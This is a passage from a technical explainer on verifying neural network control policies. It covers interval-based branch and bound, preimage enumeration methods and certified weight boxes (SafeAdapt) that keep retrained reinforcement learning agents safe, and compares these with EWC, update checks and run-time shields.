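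Verifiers therefore set a smallest box size $\epsilon$. A sound verifier must count any box still undecided at that size as not proved safe. The 2021 follow-up by Corsi and colleagues computes the violation rate formally with a tool called ProVe. They set $\epsilon$ for their robot to the precision of its laser sensor. Their splitting formula, as printed, also uses $\epsilon$ to end each half slightly short of the midpoint. This leaves a thin slice between the halves untested, so the halves would have to meet for a proof to cover all states.

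### Why the number of boxes explodes

With one input, the undecided boxes surround isolated points, and with two they line the curve that separates safe from unsafe decisions. Halving the sides of the boxes along that curve doubles their number. With $d$ inputs the boundary has $d-1$ dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number by about $2^{d-1}$. If each box's sides are one hundredth of the region's width, covering the boundary takes about a hundred boxes for two inputs, a million for four and $10^{16}$ for nine.

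A policy that is safe everywhere has no such boundary, but loose bounds or a narrow lead can still force small boxes. Halving every side of one box gives $2^d$ boxes, which is 512 for the nine inputs of the robot that Amir and colleagues verified and about 4 million for 22 inputs. In the worst case, the verifier has to cut the whole region down to size $\epsilon$. With each input scaled to run from 0 to 1, this takes

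$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{d} = 2^{\,d \log_2 (1/\epsilon)}$$

boxes, an upper limit that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, also give.

The growth is less severe if only a few inputs affect the decision and the verifier cuts only those, but choosing them well is not easy. The 2020 study found that always cutting the widest interval did not work significantly better than cutting a random one.

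Parallel computing also helps, because the boxes can be tested at the same time. ProVe uses plain interval propagation on a graphics processor and makes up for its loose bounds with many splits. On fifteen properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, it took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify, which computes tighter bounds. ProVe was slower on four of the properties, mostly easy ones, where loading the data took up much of the time. However, a graphics processor only speeds up the work by a constant factor, and the work still multiplies with each input added to the network.

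### What the semi-formal study found

The 2020 study avoided some of this cost by taking the bounds of each box from sampled points, so its violation rates are estimates. It covered three tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Actions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 | If the pole leans close to its limit, push the cart so as to bring it upright |
| TurtleBot3, driving to a target without a map | 21 | 3 | If obstacles are close on one side and ahead, turn to the other side |
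| Robot arm, reaching for a target | 9 | 12 | If a joint is at its limit, do not rotate it further |

Corsi and colleagues trained five agents per task, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and tracked the safe rate during training. It was high at first because untrained agents mostly stayed still or close to where they started. As the agents learned, it rose and fell roughly with performance, and on CartPole this continued to the end of training. Late in training, the driving robot still reached its targets, but its safe rate dropped because it had learned shorter routes that passed closer to obstacles. The robot arm showed a similar pattern. Agents with almost the same success rate could have very different safe rates, so the measure can help an engineer choose between them even when it is only an estimate.

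In the 2021 follow-up, Corsi and colleagues compared violation rates with collision rates for six aircraft networks that all earned the maximum reward. They measured how often each network broke two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. As the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 5%, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.2% to 0.7%. A network that satisfied all fifteen standard ACAS Xu properties still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so proving every property on a list does not rule out unsafe behavior that the list omits.

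The violation rate gives every state in the region equal weight, so it is not the probability of an unsafe action in use. The 2021 work calls it an upper bound on that probability and supports this with 10,000 episodes of CartPole, in which the agent rarely visited the states where it broke the rule. This need not hold elsewhere, because a policy that breaks the rule in 1% of states could spend half its time in those states.

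A controller can store the unsafe boxes and check before each action whether the current state lies in one of them. The robot arm takes about 0.01 seconds per step. At the trained arm's low violation rates, searching the whole list took less time than that, but at a violation rate of about 12% it took about a second, which is too slow.

### Boxes around visited states

Much verification work takes a state that the agent has visited, draws a small box around it for sensor noise, and proves that the policy acts safely in that box, without trying to cover the whole state space. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, the input set in step-wise verification is typically such a neighbourhood, and the survey's policy benchmarks also test sensor noise. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such local proofs give little information about how the network behaves in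 the rest of the input domain.

Local proofs can be useful, since an agent is likely to meet visited states again, but they cover very little of the state space. Suppose a network has nine inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves safety within ±0.01 of 10,000 visited states. The box around each state has a volume of $0.02^9$, so together the boxes cover at most about five trillionths of the space. The Pong guarantee described earlier is also local, because it applies to the frames from the test runs.

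*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses local boxes during training. When the robot collides, the method draws a box of fixed size around the state and marks the action that caused the collision as unsafe throughout the box. It then samples states from the box and lowers the reward according to how often the network would pick that action. The trained robots entered far fewer unsafe states. The penalty does not cover dangers in places where the robot has never collided, unless someone writes a rule for them by hand.

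A proof for every state must define the set of possible states, such as all readings the sensor can return with an obstacle close ahead, and show that the boxes being checked cover it. The same interval arithmetic can also check only some of those states, so a report that a policy "passed verification" means little without a description of the input set.

### Enumerating the unsafe regions

Some methods return the set of all inputs that lead to a given action, called the action's preimage. Computing it exactly is at least as hard as counting unsafe inputs, which is #P-hard, so researchers do not expect to find an efficient general algorithm. Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute exact preimages for small networks. The exact approach divides the input space into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces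 can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

PREMAP finds only part of the preimage. Within each box, it computes a linear lower bound on the action's lead over the others. Wherever this bound is positive, the network provably picks the action, so part of a box can be proven even when the box as a whole is undecided. The tool then splits boxes to increase the total volume of the proven parts.

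Two other methods replace proven bounds with samples. ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions*, runs branch and bound but accepts a box if all the states it samples there give the same result. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) introduced RF-ProVe in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe trains many shallow decision trees on labelled samples, takes candidate boxes from the trees, and discards any box in which new samples include an exception.

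The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares all four. The counts of pieces come from the RF-ProVe paper, where the benchmark first appeared:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Pieces | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 |
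| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 66 | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 97 | 85.4 |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 440 | 12.2 |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 |
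| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 |

Coverage is the share of the preimage that the pieces contain, and error is the share of the pieces that lies outside it. On VCAS, a set of collision avoidance networks with nine possible advisories, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration but left out 9.2% of the preimage. The researchers omitted exact enumeration from the other three tasks because the networks in those tasks are too large for it.

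The coverage figures partly reflect targets that the researchers set in advance, which were 75% for CartPole and Lunar Lander and 90% for the other two tasks. Methods missed the target only on Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft control task, where PREMAP stopped at 78.7% and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems at 85%. The survey describes the results as coverage of the unsafe preimage, but the benchmark's properties only define where a particular action scores highest. The benchmark does not label whether that action is unsafe there.

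The pieces in the exact results are proven to contain every input that leads to the action and no others. PREMAP also proves that the network picks the action at every point in its pieces, but it uses 10,000 random inputs to estimate how much of the preimage they cover. It can still prove a statement such as "the network picks this action in at least 90% of the region", because this requires only the volume of the pieces, not that of the whole preimage. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster successor that also handles convolutional networks.

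The results of ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are not proofs. If more than a fraction $1-R$ of a box were wrong, $n$ random samples would all miss the errors with probability below $R^n$. For $R = 0.995$ and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, this requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.995} \approx 1{,}379$$

samples per box, and about 3,250 if the guarantee has to hold for 10,000 boxes at once. Even when the guarantee holds, up to 0.5% of an accepted box may be wrong. The supplement to *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) reports a formal check of 252 boxes that sampling had declared safe. Two of them contained violations, in less than 0.05% of their volume. This is well within the stated tolerance, but it would sink a proof that the policy is safe in every state.

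In return, sampling is very fast. For one network with only two inputs, Marzari and colleagues needed 234 minutes to compute the exact safe rate of 79.1%, while ε-ProVe returned 78.5% in 0.4 seconds. ε-ProVe can also find regions for a formal verifier to check. In two cases, one of them a robot with 22 inputs, it classified the whole region as safe, and a formal verifier then confirmed the result.

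Sampling also extends to policies with memory, whose choices depend on hidden values carried over from earlier steps. A box around those values would include some that no real history could produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates violation rates for such policies with stated error limits. In navigation tasks, the mean estimated rate was about 1% on a four-by-four grid, 13% on an eight-by-eight grid and less than 1% on a sixteen-by-sixteen grid.

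An approximation of the unsafe states can support a safety proof if it includes some safe states, but not if it misses unsafe ones. Suppose PREMAP lists 90.8% of the states in which a policy acts unsafely. Every listed state is unsafe, but the other 9.2% are unlisted, so an agent cannot assume that an unlisted state is safe. The agent could instead rely on a list of proven safe states and switch to a backup controller everywhere else. PREMAP can also compute an outer approximation, which contains every unsafe state and possibly some safe ones. All states outside it are proven safe, and if it is empty, the policy is safe in the whole region.

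## Certifying a region of weights so that a policy can be updated

Even a proof that covers every state applies only to the weights the verifier examined, and retraining changes those weights. Engineers can certify a region of weights in advance and keep later training inside it, so they don't have to prove safety again after every training step.

### How retraining undoes safety

Training on a new lake changes the same weights that produced safe moves on the old one. The agent no longer visits the old lake, so it isn't penalized during the new training for changes that would send it into a hole there. Researchers call this loss of learned behavior catastrophic forgetting.

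In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks next to a coffee mug that it must not tip over. One of their algorithms, CPO, limits expected violations during training. Its violations jumped when the task changed from a tap to a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the button task returned. Much larger networks also forget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning makes vision-language models, which process images and text, forget earlier tasks, although recent studies had suggested that it causes less forgetting than supervised training.

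A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of old weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is the average squared derivative, with respect to weight $i$, of the log-probability of the actions recorded on the old task.

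The penalty discourages changes but does not forbid them, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. It can also be weak where the old policy was confident. If an action has probability 0.99, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.01, and the square is 0.0001. The weights that produce that logit then have an importance close to zero, even though a large enough change to them would still reverse the policy's choice.

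Coursey and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot that had to stay below a speed limit. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the average total cost per task was 7,368. Adding EWC lowered it to 6,423, while CPO's average was 496. With an ant-like robot, adding EWC raised the cost from 9,181 to 11,062. PPO ignores the speed limit from the start, so EWC had little safe behaviour to preserve. These figures mainly show that EWC does not create safety by itself. Subtracting five times the cost from the reward helped. This version, Safe EWC, avoided the jumps in violations on the mug tasks, but its success rate there was only 14%, compared with 85% for CPO.

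### The largest box of safe weights

In December 2025, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region $T$ of weights that contains the current ones and in which every network meets a stated requirement:

$$\forall \theta' \in T: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\phi(\theta', x, y)\bigr] \le q.$$

The function $\phi$ scores errors, for example by assigning 1 to a wrong classification and 0 to a right one, and $q$ is the highest average error allowed. The region that contains only the current weights satisfies this definition but permits no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region they can certify. Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so they mostly use boxes, in which each weight has its own interval.

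For any given box, IBP over the weights returns $\hat\phi(\alpha)$, an upper limit on the average error of every network inside. The vector $\alpha$ holds the half-widths of the intervals. The search then changes $\alpha$ and a number $\lambda$, which sets the price of breaking the requirement, in alternation. It is called a primal-dual search because it works on

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = \text{size}(\alpha) + \lambda\,\bigl(q - \hat\phi(\alpha)\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

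by raising $L$ through $\alpha$ and lowering it through $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta_d\,(\hat\phi(\alpha) - q)\bigr), \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta_p\, \nabla_\alpha L(\alpha, \lambda).$$

The constants $\eta_d$ and $\eta_p$ are step sizes. While the error bound is above $q$, the price $\lambda$ rises until the box shrinks. Once the bound is below $q$, the price falls and the box grows again. (The update rules printed in *Provably Safe Model Updates* have both signs the other way round, which would shrink the box and make violations cheaper.)

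The search needs gradients, so it measures error with the softmax probability of the correct class at the worst-case logit vector. It may also end with the requirement slightly violated. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore finish with a separate certificate, which counts the examples that every network in the box provably classifies correctly.

### What the largest box looks like

A policy with two weights shows how the search divides the available room. Suppose the safe action's lead over the only unsafe one is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, both weights are 1, and the input is $(1, 0.1)$. The lead is 1.1, and the lowest lead in a box with half-widths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ is

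$$1.1 - \alpha_1 - 0.1\,\alpha_2.$$

The box with the largest area that keeps this from falling below zero has $\alpha_1 = 0.55$ and $\alpha_2 = 5.5$. Each weight uses up half of the lead, and the second gets ten times as much room because it has a tenth of the effect. With $p$ weights, the same calculation gives

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\text{lead}}{p\,|x_i|},$$

so each weight can use only a fraction $1/p$ of the lead. The formula is exact only for a single linear layer and one input, but it suggests why a box around a network with thousands of weights is narrow in the directions that matter.

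After each training step, the program clips every weight that has left its interval:

$$\theta \leftarrow \min\bigl(\max(\hat\theta,\ \theta^* - \alpha),\ \theta^* + \alpha\bigr).$$

If a step moves the first weight from 1.0 to 0.2, clipping returns it to 0.45. Clipping gives the nearest point in the box because each weight has its own limits. Here the clipping was unnecessary if the second weight did not also change, because a first weight of 0.2 would still leave the safe action ahead by 0.3. A box must allow for the worst combination of all the weights, so it excludes many safe networks.

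The largest box is not necessarily the most useful for learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examined one search in which the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came early. Later growth apparently went to weights with little effect on the output. This fits the formula above, in which the interval for a weight with $x_i = 0$ could grow without limit and add to the volume while the other intervals stay fixed.

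They therefore stop the search early and save boxes along the way. During training, they project the weights onto the nearest saved box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current data. Each saved box has its own certificate, so the guarantee holds whichever box they choose.

If the network learns several tasks in sequence, its weights have to stay in the intersection of the boxes for all earlier tasks, which can only shrink as tasks are added. Keeping some old data allows a new search for a box around the current weights, which can give the network more room to learn.

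A certificate computed from a finite set of images does not automatically apply to images outside the set. For errors scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, adds a safety margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2N}}$$

for $N$ independent examples and a failure probability of $p$. With 1,000 examples and $p = 0.001$ the margin is 5.9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 1.9. This holds only if the examples played no part in choosing the box, so the search and the final certificate need separate data.

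### Tests on classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first split the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a small convolutional network on one pair after another. In the hardest version, the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far without being told which pair an image came from. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy was competitive with EWC and other common methods that offer no guarantee.

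The guarantee can leave very little room for learning. In a two-task version of the same test, a network confined to an ordinary box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on the second pair of digits. Freezing the 5% of weights most important to the first pair, and searching for a box over the rest, raised this to 0.39. The best result came from using some of the second pair's data in advance to find the weights that pair would need, and freezing the other 82.5%. Accuracy then averaged 0.73 over 15 runs but varied considerably between them. Freezing 95% reduced it to 0.07 or less.

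The two-weight example suggests a reason for the improvement. If only 17.5% of the weights may change, each can use almost six times as large a share of the lead. But limiting the changes this way requires knowing something about the next task, and engineers often don't.

Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds with the box, 16 seconds without it and 70 seconds with InterContiNet, the earlier method based on weight intervals. The search for the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds, according to figures from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, although they attribute most of the extra time to it.

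In their largest tests, they kept the language models fixed and trained only a linear layer on the models' text representations. They used commercial language models, trained the layer to recognise hate speech in one dataset, and then updated it on five others. They report useful lower limits on accuracy on the original dataset, and results on the new datasets that were sometimes as good as EWC's. These tests avoid the main weakness of IBP because the inputs to the linear layer are known numbers and each logit has its own weights, so the intervals are exact and all logits can take their worst values together. The results are therefore little evidence that changes deep inside a language model can be certified.

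### SafeAdapt step by step

SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, applies these boxes to policies. They call the certified weight region a Rashomon set. The term usually means a set of models that all perform nearly as well as the best one, as in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). SafeAdapt's region contains only safe policies, but some of them may be useless.

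The method starts with a policy trained on the old task. A policy trained for reward alone may still choose an unsafe action in a state that the agent rarely visits, and one such state rules out any certified region around the policy. Anisimov and colleagues therefore fine-tune the policy on the safety-critical states until it acts safely in all of them.

SafeAdapt has three phases. In the first, a program applies the unsafe-action label to every state and action, and lists each safety-critical state with its safe actions. The list does not depend on which states the current policy visits, so it includes safety-critical states that this policy always avoids but the agent may reach after retraining changes its route.

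The second phase searches for the largest box of weights around the current policy. Let $\underline{m}(s;\alpha)$ be the lower limit on the safe mass in state $s$ for all weights in the box, computed from the logit intervals and the worst-case logit vector. The search solves

$$\max_{\alpha > 0}\ \sum_i \ln \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{s \in S_{sc}} \underline{m}(s;\alpha) > \frac{M}{1+M},$$

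where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. The sum of logarithms grows with the volume of the box, and it falls without limit if any half-width approaches zero, so every weight keeps at least a little freedom. The safe-mass condition guides the search, but Anisimov and colleagues keep the last box for which every greedy choice in the list is provably safe.

In the third phase, PPO trains the policy on the new task, and the program clips the policy network's weights back into the box after every gradient step. PPO also trains a second network that estimates future reward, but its weights need no limits because it does not choose actions.

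### The theorem and its four assumptions

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, so the list of safety-critical states can be complete.
2. Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
3. The original policy exceeds the safe-mass threshold in every safety-critical state.
4. The deployed agent acts greedily.

Under these assumptions, if IBP proves the safe-mass condition for the box, then every policy in the box takes a safe action in every safety-critical state. This follows because each state's threshold is at most $M/(1+M)$, and a safe mass above that threshold guarantees a safe greedy action. Clipping keeps the weights in the box, so the guarantee holds after every training step, for any training algorithm and starting state.

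The third assumption is less restrictive than it may seem, because any policy whose greedy action is always unique and safe passes the safe-mass test at a low enough temperature.

The theorem covers only the old task. While the agent learns to cross the new lake, it can fall into any of the new holes, and the certificate doesn't limit how often. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that the box may contain no policy that reaches the goal on either lake.

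Their appendix also contains a faulty example for the reverse test, which proves the greedy action unsafe if the safe mass is below $1/(1+U)$, where $U$ is the number of unsafe actions. The example is meant to show that an unsafe policy can fail to meet this condition. It has three actions, of which only the first is safe, so the threshold is 1/3, not 1/2 as printed. But the policy in the example, with probabilities $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, is safe, so it doesn't show anything about unsafe policies. If the threshold were 1/2, the example would refute the test, because the safe mass would be below the threshold while the greedy action is safe. A correct example is $(0.35, 0.60, 0.05)$, where the safe mass is above 1/3 but the greedy action is the second, which is unsafe.

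### Reading the two certificate plots

The appendix plots of logit intervals and worst-case action probabilities on the standard lake are easy to misread. The logit plot shows each cell's worst case over all the weights in the box. Different cells may reach their worst cases at different weights, so the box may contain no one policy that is at its worst in every cell.

The probabilities in the other plot depend on the temperature $\tau$, which the caption does not give, and Anisimov and colleagues never state how their search parameter $T$ relates to it. If $T$ multiplies the logits, as its range suggests, and the plot uses the same setting, the probabilities apply at a temperature of 0.1 or lower. With one safe and one unsafe action and a worst-case lead of 0.3, the safe action has probability 0.95 at temperature 0.1 but only 0.57 at temperature 1. The plot therefore should not be used to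 estimate how often a sampling agent would step into a hole.

### What SafeAdapt preserved

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained PPO training and with EWC, using ten random seeds per method. The second environment, Poisoned Apple, is a five-by-five grid in which an agent earns a point for each safe apple and loses one for each poisoned apple. The policies for Poisoned Apple had two hidden layers of 256 units, versus 64 for Frozen Lake. The new task changed the positions of the holes in Frozen Lake or the apples in Poisoned Apple.

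Before retraining, every policy was safe in all safety-critical states of the old task. The averages after retraining are below. "Safe states" is the share of the old task's safety-critical states in which the greedy action is safe, and "safe runs" is the share of runs on the old task without an unsafe event.

| Environment | Method | Safe states | Safe runs | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
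| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
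| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | Unconstrained | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | Unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the standard lake, unconstrained training left seven of the eight safety-critical cells safe in every seed, but nine of the ten agents fell into a hole because of the remaining cell. SafeAdapt kept all ten agents safe, as the theorem guarantees. Nine of them could also still reach the goal on the old lake, a result the theorem does not cover.

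SafeAdapt's advantage is smaller in Poisoned Apple. Unconstrained training and EWC produced some unsafe choices there too, but only in states that the agents never reached during the test runs. Old-task reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with SafeAdapt, the same drop as with unconstrained training, so the method preserved safety but not skill. The success rate on the new task does not help to compare the methods, because it is 1.00 for all of them and even for the original policy, whose reward of −0.04 suggests that it collected a poisoned apple along with the safe one.

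SafeAdapt's success on Frozen Lake may come partly from an indicator that tells the policy which task it is in, which the policy receives along with the agent's position. If the indicator for the new task is zero on the old lake, its weights don't affect any certified logit, so the certificate doesn't limit them. PPO can then use these weights to change the agent's moves only on the new lake. Poisoned Apple has no such indicator, and Anisimov and colleagues describe it as the harder setting for this reason.

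The comparison with EWC is also somewhat uneven. SafeAdapt uses the complete list of safe actions, while EWC estimates the importance of each weight from at most 1,000 states from the original training. The settings list only one penalty strength, 5,000. A stronger penalty, or one computed on the safety-critical states, might have preserved more safety, but it would not have guaranteed it.

The 8×8 lake is the only one where SafeAdapt learned the new task less reliably than the other methods, with a success rate of 0.88. The reported standard deviation of 0.33 matches seven successes in eight runs and can't result from ten runs, so two seeds are probably missing for this layout. With one failure in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate extends from under 1% to about 53%, so the drop is weak evidence that larger lakes leave too little room for learning.

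*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, a follow-up by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, extends the tests to Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The method, CertAlign, was again the only one that provably preserved the old behaviour, and it could still learn something new. But the spacecraft's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite list can contain every state. A guarantee for the whole task would therefore have to combine boxes of weights with boxes of states.

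### Checking each update afterwards

On a small lake, it is much simpler to check each updated policy directly. After each update, a program can run the network on the eight safety-critical cells and reject the update if any top-scoring action is unsafe. This test is exact, needs no intervals and accepts safe policies whose weights lie outside the box.

Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, develop this idea for tasks with too many states to list. Their program sets aside some old inputs and measures how much the update changes the action probabilities on each one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the divergence is too large on any of these inputs, the program tries a smaller step in the same direction, and it rejects the update if no step is small enough.

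Ariq and Shahid tested the program on phone-sensor data from people doing six activities, with a limit of 0.05 on the divergence. Average forgetting fell from 1.01 percentage points to zero, and final accuracy fell from 93.04% to 88.48%. A classifier that never changed after the first group of people also forgot nothing but reached only 84.42% accuracy.

The greedy action can change even when the divergence is small. If the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe action change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is about 0.0008, far below the limit, yet a greedy agent now takes the unsafe action. To keep the greedy action safe, the program would have to check the ranking of the actions directly.

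Checks of this kind need the old inputs, and checks of safety also need the labels, every time somebody updates the policy. With a certified box, comparing each new weight with its limits is enough. A company could give customers both its policy and the box, and they could retrain the policy without seeing the original data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention a similar use for medical software, because the US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers to plan updates in advance if they can show that the updates will be safe.

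### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

SafeAdapt requires somebody to label every unsafe action before training. With the same label, the deployed program could simply remove unsafe actions from the choice:

$$a = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(s)} z_a(s).$$

Such a filter is a simple form of shielding. More elaborate shields use a model of the environment to determine which actions are dangerous. SPICE, the method of *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, learns a model of how the environment changes in a single time step, uses it to compute whether a planned sequence of actions is safe, and intervenes when the policy proposes an unsafe action.

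Anisimov and colleagues reply that a shield does not make the policy itself safe. The agent depends on the shield working every time it acts, and the shield may hide that the policy no longer behaves safely on its own. They also note that shields typically require an abstract model of the environment, whereas SafeAdapt needs only the label.

The last point does not apply to the simple filter, which uses the same label as SafeAdapt. On the standard lake, the filter is a table with eight entries. It gives the same guarantee for a greedy agent and a stronger one for a sampling agent, whose chance of an unsafe action becomes zero. It also lets PPO learn the new task without restricting the weights. A filter need not hide forgetting, since it can record how often it intervenes.

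A better objection to the filter is that it makes safety depend on a separate mechanism. A programming error could disable the filter, or someone could copy the weights into a product that lacks it. In both cases, a policy from the certified region would still be safe on the old task. The certificate is also useful if the label is available during development but not in operation, for example because it comes from a simulator that has the positions of the holes. Even then, the developers could store the finished list as a table, unless it is too long for the device.

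A filter may also keep an agent safe without preserving its ability to do the old task. Unconstrained training reduced the old-task reward to zero on every lake, and blocking steps into holes would not necessarily get the agents to the goal again. SafeAdapt's agents usually still reached the goal. The experiments did not include a filtered agent, so it is unknown whether SafeAdapt keeps more of the old skill than a filter does, and whether this is worth the restrictions on learning.

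Developers can also use both, with the filter as a backup. Anisimov and colleagues propose another combination, in which a shield that looks several steps ahead supplies the label for SafeAdapt. The certified region could then exclude policies that enter a state like cell 6 of the slippery lake, from which every move may end in a hole.

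## From single decisions to whole runs

The certificates described so far cover one decision at a time, but an agent makes thousands of decisions in a run. Verifying that it will never fall into a hole during the run also requires a model of how each action affects the environment.

### Greedy agents: a proof by induction

A greedy agent never enters an unsafe state if four conditions hold:

1. It starts outside the set $S_u$ of unsafe states.
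2. The unsafe-action label is correct, so an action labelled safe never leads to an unsafe state at the next step.
3. Every state the agent can reach has at least one safe action.
4. The dominance test passes in every safety-critical state the agent can reach.

The proof is by induction over the steps of the run. The first state $s_0$ is outside $S_u$ by the first condition. Suppose $s_t$ is outside $S_u$. If $s_t$ is safety-critical, the dominance test proves that its top-scoring action is safe; otherwise, all its actions are safe. The greedy agent therefore takes a safe action, so $s_{t+1}$ is also outside $S_u$ by the second condition. Hence the run never enters $S_u$, however long it lasts.

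A state without a safe action fails the dominance test, so the fourth condition implies the third. The third is worth stating separately because it concerns the environment, and training cannot fix a violation of it.

The exact set of states the agent can reach is often unknown. A verifier can instead use an invariant, which is any larger set that contains the starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no exit under the agent's policy. The proof works if conditions 2 to 4 hold throughout the invariant.

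The argument also covers a certified weight region. Each step relies only on the current greedy action being safe, so the weights can change during a run as long as they stay inside the region and its certificate covers every safety-critical state in the invariant.

### Dead ends

The third condition fails easily. Suppose a robot that cannot reverse comes to a junction. It can drive past or turn into a three-cell corridor with a pit at the far end. Inside the corridor it can keep left or right, and either action moves it one cell forward.

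The one-step label marks both actions in the third cell as unsafe, because the pit comes next. It marks every action at the junction and in the first two cells as safe. A policy that turns into the corridor therefore breaks no rule at the junction, and the dominance test has no unsafe action to check there. The first unsafe label appears only when the robot can no longer avoid the pit.

Working backwards from the unsafe states corrects the labels. Start with $D_0 = S_u$ and keep adding states in which every action might lead into the set:

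$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : P(s' \in D_k \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for every action } a \,\}.$$

In the example, the first round adds the third cell of the corridor, the second round adds the second cell and the third round adds the first. The fourth round adds nothing because the robot can still drive past the junction. Call the final set $D$. The multi-step label is

$$U^*(s,a) = 1 \iff P(s' \in D \mid s,a) > 0,$$

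and it marks turning into the corridor as unsafe.

Every state outside $D$ now has a safe action, because another round would have added any state without one. The third condition therefore holds if the agent starts outside $D$. From a state inside $D$, every policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state. If the number of states is finite, the procedure takes at most that many rounds. It requires knowing which next states are possible, but not how probable they are.

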